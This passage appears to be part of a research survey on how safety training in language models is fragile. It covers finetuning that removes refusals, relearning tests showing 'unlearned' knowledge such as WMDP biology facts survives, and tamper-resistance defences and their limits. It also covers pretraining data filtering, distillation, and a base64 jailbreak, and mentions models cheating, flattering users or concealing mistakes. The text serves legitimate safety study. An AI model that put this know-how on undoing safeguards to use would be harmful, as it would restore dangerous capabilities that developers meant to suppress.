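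This is good evidence that shallowness depends partly on how developers train. But Kumar and colleagues mainly used models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose original safety training had been removed, and they trained only a small set of added weights. The original models already gave harmful answers only rarely, so the method had little to improve. The attacks were jailbreaks and supplied openings, so they don't show whether the deeper training would survive further finetuning. The results from the recovery examples give reason to doubt that it would.

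### Why later training undoes it

Token depth explains where safety training acts, but not why finetuning on ordinary data would weaken its effects. Researchers have proposed several explanations that make different predictions.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute the fragility to the amount of data. They treat a model as a compressor of text, since predicting text well and compressing it well are equivalent. Let $\mathcal{D}_1$ be the pretraining data, $\mathcal{D}_2$ the much smaller safety data, and $l$ the amount of new finetuning data relative to $\mathcal{D}_2$. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model fits the two older datasets, their theorem states that

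$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_1|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|} \gg 1$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "of the order of". If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the safety data, new data damages the model's fit to the safety data on the order of 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues call this pull back towards pretraining "elasticity". It offers an answer to question 78, which is that the large amount of pretraining data makes models slow to forget their pretraining but quick to forget their safety training.

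The theorem assumes that the model fits all three datasets together, but in practice finetuning comes after pretraining and usually leaves out the pretraining data. The theorem also assumes a particular statistical distribution of texts, which the researchers consider their main theoretical limitation.

Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended up lower. In other tests, this rebound grew with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and with pretraining data, from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. If elasticity holds, safety training should therefore become more fragile as models grow. TamperBench's results for larger models fit this prediction, though better-written answers could also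 explain them.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from a puzzle. Safety seems to depend on a few directions among the billions in which a model's parameters can move, so training on something unrelated should almost always miss them. They argue that it does miss them at first, but that its path then bends. After a short training time $t$, the parameters have moved by

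$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + \dots$$

where $\theta^*$ is the starting point and $g$ is the gradient of the new task's loss there. If $g$ has almost no component in the safety-sensitive directions, the first term does no harm. The second term comes from the curvature of the new task's loss and can point straight into those directions, where the movement then grows as $t^2$. Near the starting point, the loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as $t^4$. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, which could make a smooth process look like a sudden collapse.

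The argument requires that safety depends on a few directions, that the new task initially avoids them, and that the task's curvature leads into them. It also assumes that the starting model already gives ideally safe answers, although the researchers say a weaker assumption would do. They confirmed that a few directions dominate in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They also scored how far each finetuning run moved a model in those directions. For ordinary finetuning, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones, but it didn't work for LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added weights. Neither test measured whether safety falls with the fourth power of training time. The rapid collapse of safety when models are finetuned on harmful examples isn't evidence for this either, because such data can push the model into the sensitive directions from the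 first step.

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, those directions are sharply curved, so small movements along them do great damage. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found instead that safety training made the model about a hundred times less sensitive in its most sensitive direction across most layers. Finetuning on 100 ordinary examples then raised the sensitivity again, 11.2-fold in part of the last layer. Both groups agree that a few directions dominate, but they disagree about how fragile a safety-trained model is before further finetuning.

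Guo and colleagues argue that the finetuned model still represents a request as harmful, but that this representation no longer leads to a refusal, which they call a failure of "routing". Finetuning on the 100 ordinary examples raised the harmfulness rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 75.4%. When they translated each layer's internal state into the tokens it favoured, refusal still grew stronger through the later layers, but compliance overtook it.

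They also copied the last layer's state from the safe model into the damaged one at the point where the answer begins. This restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. The high figure is unsurprising because the last layer's state directly determines the first token, so copying it should restore most of the refusal wherever in the network the damage began.

The repair experiments are better evidence. Ten safety examples brought the harmfulness rate back to 0%, and ten are too few to teach a model what counts as harmful across 11 categories. Even without further training, beginning the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut one damaged model's harmfulness rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. These results suggest that a damaged model retains what it learned about safety, by the same reasoning used to infer that a safety-trained model retains hidden capabilities. The experiments covered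 only two model families, at 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers' own safety training used supervised finetuning and DPO, so the results may not hold for models trained with other forms of RLHF.

One of their comparisons also counts against elasticity as a full explanation, since a pull towards pretraining should affect anything a model learned from a small dataset. Finetuning raised Qwen2.5's score on a test of news knowledge from 32.1 to 39.4, and training on 100 ordinary examples then reduced it only to 37.9. The same number of examples raised the harmfulness rate of safety-trained versions of the model from zero to around 70%. Refusals seem more fragile than other finetuned behaviour, and a plausible reason is that they depend on a few opening tokens.

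### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The wrapper and routing results fit the broader superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and others proposed in 2023. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, while alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. They had turned a base model into a good assistant with only 1,000 examples. But nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely enough to establish what evidence would count against the hypothesis.

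Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition based on the length of computer programs. The complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$, given a model with parameters $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches that score when it can use the model:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

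The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. The hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a very long program without the model but only a short one with it.

With a 151-kilobyte program, about the size of one photograph, the pretrained Olmo3-32B solved 78.4% of a set of school mathematics problems. With a program of about half a kilobyte, it solved 72.2%. Without such a program, none of the three pretrained models in the study solved more than 29.6%. These sizes are upper limits on the program length needed, because a shorter program might exist and there is no general way to find the shortest one. They exclude standard software libraries and the model itself.

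Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and following instructions, but not refusals. They suggest that the same approach could measure how much a model's release would help with a dangerous task, by comparing the shortest programs for the task with and without the model. Finetuning needed little information in their tests, but it could still have changed much of the model, because a few kilobytes of training examples can alter weights throughout a network.

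Critics of the hypothesis point out that more finetuning often keeps helping. Raghavendra and others found in 2024 that on many tasks a few examples were not enough to reach a model's best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the definition includes a target score, so a short program can reach a good score while the best score takes far more information. In their own tests, the smallest pretrained model reached its best mathematics score only with programs of about 6.2 gigabytes. Their reply reconciles the two findings but makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because they set no threshold for how short a program or how high a score must be.

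Finetuning can also teach a model something new. In the letter-counting experiments, some models that had barely practised counting b in pretraining learned to count it properly, but only with larger updates and finetuning data in which the shortcut sometimes failed. OpenAI's finetuned gpt-oss also gained some biology skill beyond what its refusals had hidden. A thin wrapper is therefore a common result of finetuning under particular conditions, but heavier training can add new abilities.

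In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) looked at where in the network finetuning makes its changes. He compared six open-weight base models with their finetuned versions, asking them whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states could tell the texts apart well, but the models themselves answered poorly, and finetuning made their answers worse on average. When the models were asked whether statements containing "not" were true, finetuning improved the answers of several models whose internal states already contained the right answer before finetuning.

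Both results suggest that finetuning mainly changes how a model uses what it represents, and Laubrock considers his findings about the representation of texts largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis. However, he also looked for where the change occurred in two models with published checkpoints from each stage of training, by joining the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. The weights responsible were in the early layers for the authorship task and the middle layers for the truth task, so the change was not confined to the end of the network.

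This makes it risky to assume that safety finetuning affects only the last layers, although none of the tasks involved refusing a harmful request. Researchers could run the same experiment on refusals using any model whose developer has released checkpoints from before and after safety training.

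## Tests of whether a capability was removed or only suppressed

When a finetuned model fails to answer a question, it may lack the necessary knowledge, or finetuning may have only suppressed that knowledge. An ordinary test can't distinguish the two because the output looks the same. The difference matters for safety because a jailbreak or a little further training can bring back suppressed knowledge, whereas anyone who wants to restore missing knowledge has to supply it.

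Unlearning is training meant to remove specific knowledge or capabilities from a model. In 2024 Anwar and colleagues cited methods that made a model seem to forget a whole subject, but also tests showing that some of the knowledge remained. They asked whether unlearning could remove knowledge precisely (question 82 of their agenda) and how to benchmark such methods reliably (question 83).

Researchers often use a relearning test, a short finetuning run that checks whether supposedly removed knowledge comes back faster than the model could learn it from scratch. It is hard to decide what counts as fast because, after a short run, it is unclear how many steps a model that never had the knowledge would have needed. If the run is long, the training data may teach the answers again.

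### Testing on facts the finetuning left out

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test in which the model doesn't see the tested answers after unlearning. They apply an unlearning method to a set of unrelated facts and split the set at random into two parts, $T$ and $V$. They then finetune the model on $T$ and test it on $V$. The facts in $T$ don't help the model guess those in $V$, so if it answers questions about $V$ correctly, the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. Finetuning on $T$ can make that knowledge accessible again because the unlearning suppressed both parts in the same way.

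Their definition of removal comes from information theory. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $U$ for the unlearning method, removal is complete when

$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. When it is zero, even a perfect inspection of the parameters after unlearning would not help someone guess the right year. Nobody can compute $I$ for a real model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on $V$ as a substitute.

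They tested three methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Gradient difference reverses ordinary training on the target facts while training normally on material the model should keep. RMU disturbs the model's internal activations when it processes the target text. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. The target facts came from pretraining and included the dates of twentieth-century events and answers to questions from WMDP, a public test of fairly harmless knowledge used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. For each dataset, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others.

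They compared each unlearned model with the original model after the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

The rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce that accuracy to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the target facts.

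Two further experiments support this reading. Deeb and Roger invented random birthdays for random names and retrained a model that had never seen them on some of the birthdays ($T$). Its accuracy on the held-back birthdays ($V$) never exceeded 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so training on $T$ had not taught it $V$. They also built a model known to contain hidden facts by teaching birthdays to the first half of its layers and then training only the second half to conceal them. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back up to 83%.

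Unlearning worked better on facts learned through finetuning. For the random birthdays, gradient difference and wrong-answer training left recovery rates below 35%. Guessing alone would produce a rate of at least 25%, so these methods may have removed nearly all of this knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that finetuned knowledge is shallower, in line with the wrapper result, though they tested only one such dataset. Benchmarks that implant facts and then unlearn them could therefore overstate how well a method works on knowledge from pretraining.

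A high recovery rate is good evidence that a method only suppressed the facts, but a low one doesn't prove that it removed them. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering some might not uncover the rest. The test also requires facts that can't be guessed from one another, so it can't be used on broad capabilities such as writing code. Its answer to question 82 is discouraging, but applies only to facts.

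### Unlearning methods since 2024

Later methods have not changed this answer much. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran relearning tests on nine earlier methods using Llama-3.1-8B. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, and counted the steps until the model scored above 60% on WMDP's biology questions. At the lowest rate, TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, held the score at 31% for 510 steps, so a test at that rate alone would have made it look successful. At five times that rate, the score passed 60% in about 126 steps. At the two highest rates, the score passed 60% in 70 steps or fewer on average for all nine methods.

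Rosati and colleagues also proposed a defence of their own, SpecDef, which shows why slow relearning is not evidence of removal. It rewrites a weight matrix $\theta = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ lists how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest of these values, for instance by 10,000, to give $\tilde\Sigma$. It then inserts an extra layer that cancels the change:

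$$\underbrace{U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top}_{\text{extra layer}}\;\underbrace{U\tilde\Sigma V^\top}_{\text{new matrix}} = U\Sigma V^\top = \theta$$

SpecDef leaves the model's outputs unchanged but makes the loss so steep that updates of ordinary size make training collapse, while updates small enough to be stable have almost no effect. It removes no knowledge, but the model would still pass a removal test that counted relearning steps. Rosati and colleagues proved that for a broad class of methods that slow training, including their own, an attacker with enough expertise can restore fast training with a linear increase in the model's size.

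In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) describe BECON, an "immunization" method that also works by slowing training. It flattens the loss on harmful data around the released parameters, so that each update helps an attacker little, and it makes the surrounding curvature more uneven. They tested it by unlearning WMDP biology knowledge from a 7-billion-parameter model and then retraining the model on 60 examples. Accuracy returned to 63% without BECON but only to 36% with it.

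That is an improvement, but an attack with only 60 examples is very small. When Nguyen and colleagues finetuned a Llama-2 model on harmful requests and answers, BECON kept the harmfulness rate at 1.0% after five passes through the data. After 50 passes the rate was 50.2%, compared with 55.1% for TAR and 43.4% for another defence, RepNoise. After 100 passes all three were between 52% and 56%. They conclude that BECON slows harmful finetuning but doesn't prevent it.

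Relearning tests don't measure precision, which is also part of Question 82. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) examines 12 unlearning methods by measuring how strongly a model's loss on a text depends on each parameter, before and after unlearning. It compares the target material, related material the model should keep, and general text. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU shifted this measure by 7.1% for the target and 6.0% for the related material, a difference within the margin of error, but by only 0.2% for general text. RMU thus affected roughly the right subject but didn't clearly separate the dangerous material from related harmless material. Three of the 12 methods barely changed the measure for any text. Ataee and Triantafillou caution that a large shift is evidence of structural change but not proof of removal, so their method complements relearning tests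 and can't replace them.

### Training on a model's internal states

Anwar and colleagues placed some hope in latent adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training needs prompts that make a model misbehave, and searching for them automatically is slow because text comes in discrete tokens. Latent adversarial training instead searches for small changes to the model's internal activations that would produce the unwanted output, then finetunes the model to behave well despite them. A model that withstands any such change should also withstand the prompts that would have caused those changes, including prompts nobody has thought of. But Anwar and colleagues also thought that defending against activations no real prompt could produce might weaken the model against real prompts.

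Circuit breaking alters the activations themselves. Developers choose a set of harmful texts and a set of harmless ones, then train small sets of added weights at several layers. The training keeps activations for harmless text as they were but pushes those for harmful text into directions at right angles to the original ones, which should scramble the information that later layers need.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking alone and combined with latent adversarial training. The two versions performed about equally overall, although the combination tended to resist some prompt attacks better. Both suppressed proxy knowledge about dangerous biology well in ordinary tests, but this protection quickly failed when the researchers finetuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. Latent adversarial training therefore helped against some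 prompt attacks, as Anwar et al. hoped, but didn't make the suppression durable.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

If finetuning can't reliably remove knowledge, developers can try to keep a model from acquiring it. In 2024, Anwar and colleagues thought changes to pretraining might be more promising than unlearning, but they called effective data filtering an open problem. *Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough test of the idea in language models. Stephen Casper and Tomek Korbak co-wrote both papers.

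O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on the full data. For the others, an automatic filter removed documents about dual-use biology, meaning biology with both beneficial and harmful applications. A keyword search cleared more than 90% of documents for use. The stricter version of the filter discarded everything the search had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a trained classifier to restore some flagged documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

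Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their general abilities showed no measurable loss.

O'Brien and colleagues then finetuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this finetuning for up to 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. They report a more than tenfold improvement over the post-training methods. Finetuning on unrelated text had undone circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

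Rosati and colleagues got a less favourable result with one of these models, which passed 60% on WMDP's biology questions after about 126 steps at their highest learning rate. The two results aren't directly comparable. Even the unfiltered model scored only about 50% at the end of pretraining, so some of the gain may come from learning to answer this kind of question. Still, the result is a reason not to treat 10,000 steps as a guaranteed minimum.

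Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models answered them well. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the passages, so the two methods complement each other. But no defence, alone or combined, withstood an attack that finetuned the model and then supplied the text. A company that keeps its model's parameters private could even benefit from the model's ability to use supplied text, because the company could give a database of sensitive material only to users it trusts.

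How much protection 10,000 steps provides depends on whether an attacker lacks computing power or training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter takes less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues agree that their figure is not large in absolute terms, but they expect the training data to be the bottleneck. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. On this view, filtering protects a model mainly because the missing text is hard to replace.

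Maiwald and colleagues studied a case where that protection is absent. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and most of the relevant data is public. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without proteins from viruses. Filtering mainly reduced performance on viral proteins, and its effect grew with model size. Going from the smallest model to the largest improved predictions of how mutations affect proteins. Filtered models got 99% of this improvement for non-viral proteins but only 36% for viral ones. Finetuning on the withheld sequences then restored almost all the lost performance, and the computing cost was under $80 even for the largest model.

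The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". It adds that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's parameters. The study trained one model of each kind, used a single architecture, and measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm. Recovery also took more resources in larger models, which could become a serious obstacle at much larger sizes.

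This recovery doesn't mean that the filtered models had retained the knowledge, because Maiwald and colleagues gave them the missing data and they could have learned it for the first time. A model can lack knowledge and still learn it with little training. Some withheld knowledge may nevertheless survive filtering. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that simple classifiers could find dual-use signals in the internal representations of biological models, which suggests that a model can partly infer what a filter left out.

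### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering has worked less well against toxicity and other harmful behaviour. In 2025, Maini et al. and Li et al. each filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text from pretraining data. After safety finetuning, their filtered models were sometimes easier to attack with prompts than unfiltered ones. Both groups speculated that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to some extent to avoid it. O'Brien et al. attacked the Maini et al. models by finetuning them and also found no consistent benefit from filtering.

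O'Brien and colleagues speculate that their findings differ from these because the outcome depends on what the filter targets. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't easily reconstruct it. A propensity, such as toxicity or willingness to attempt a harmful request, doesn't require precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from many kinds of text. The experiments they compare used different models, data and attacks, so a direct test would have to filter both kinds of material from the same dataset.

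If they are right, filtering is mainly a defence against misuse. It can keep a model from learning what an attacker wants to know, so that even a model willing to help would fail. For Anwar and colleagues, alignment concerns what a model is "trying" to do. A model needs no rare facts to cheat on a task, flatter a user or conceal a mistake, so developers can't prevent these behaviours by leaving out a small set of documents. They still have to shape these propensities through training, and how that training generalises is uncertain.

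Propensities are also harder to test. They can't be split into the independent facts that Deeb and Roger's method requires. If a few examples make a safe model comply with harmful requests again, the original tendency to comply may have survived, or the examples may have created a new one. The rapid loss of refusals after finetuning is therefore better evidence that dangerous knowledge survived safety training than that a hidden tendency to misuse it survived.

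### Capabilities nobody has looked for

Every method so far starts from something the developer knows about. Unlearning and circuit breaking need examples of the unwanted material, and the *Deep Ignorance* filter drew its keywords from 24,453 documents on a chosen subject. Latent adversarial training can guard against unforeseen ways of triggering an unwanted output, but someone still has to specify the output. Pretraining also gives models abilities that nobody chose. Anwar and colleagues compare an unknown capability to a "zero-day vulnerability", a software flaw that attackers can exploit before the developer knows it exists. GPT-4's ability to read base64 was an unknown capability of this kind until researchers used it for a jailbreak.

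Wider testing can reveal unknown capabilities, but developers can never be certain that none remain. Question 84 is therefore whether they could remove unknown capabilities without identifying them, by compressing or distilling a model. Distillation trains a new model to imitate an existing one. The new model learns mainly from what the old one does on the training inputs, so it might not learn an ability that the old model never uses on those inputs.

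As evidence that distillation might remove capabilities, Anwar and colleagues cite a 2023 observation that GPT-4 Turbo, which they describe as a compressed and distilled version of GPT-4, was much worse at reading text in cipher. The two commercial products may have differed in other ways, though, and researchers already knew to test this ability. In 2025 Lee and others showed that distilling a model on filtered data can robustly suppress a capability. But their models had no more than 500 million parameters, they tested at most 500 steps of adversarial finetuning, and they too had chosen the capability in advance. Neither result shows that distillation removes capabilities nobody has identified. Distillation could also remove rare abilities that users value, which is why Anwar and colleagues also ask, in question 84, what kinds of capability a model loses through distillation.

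Some evidence counts against using compression to remove unknown capabilities. Quantization, a common form of compression, stores each parameter with less numerical precision. Ataee and Triantafillou cite a 2025 study in which quantization restored knowledge that models had supposedly unlearned, perhaps because rounding erased the small changes that unlearning had made. A developer who compressed a model to remove unknown capabilities could therefore restore ones it had supposedly unlearned.
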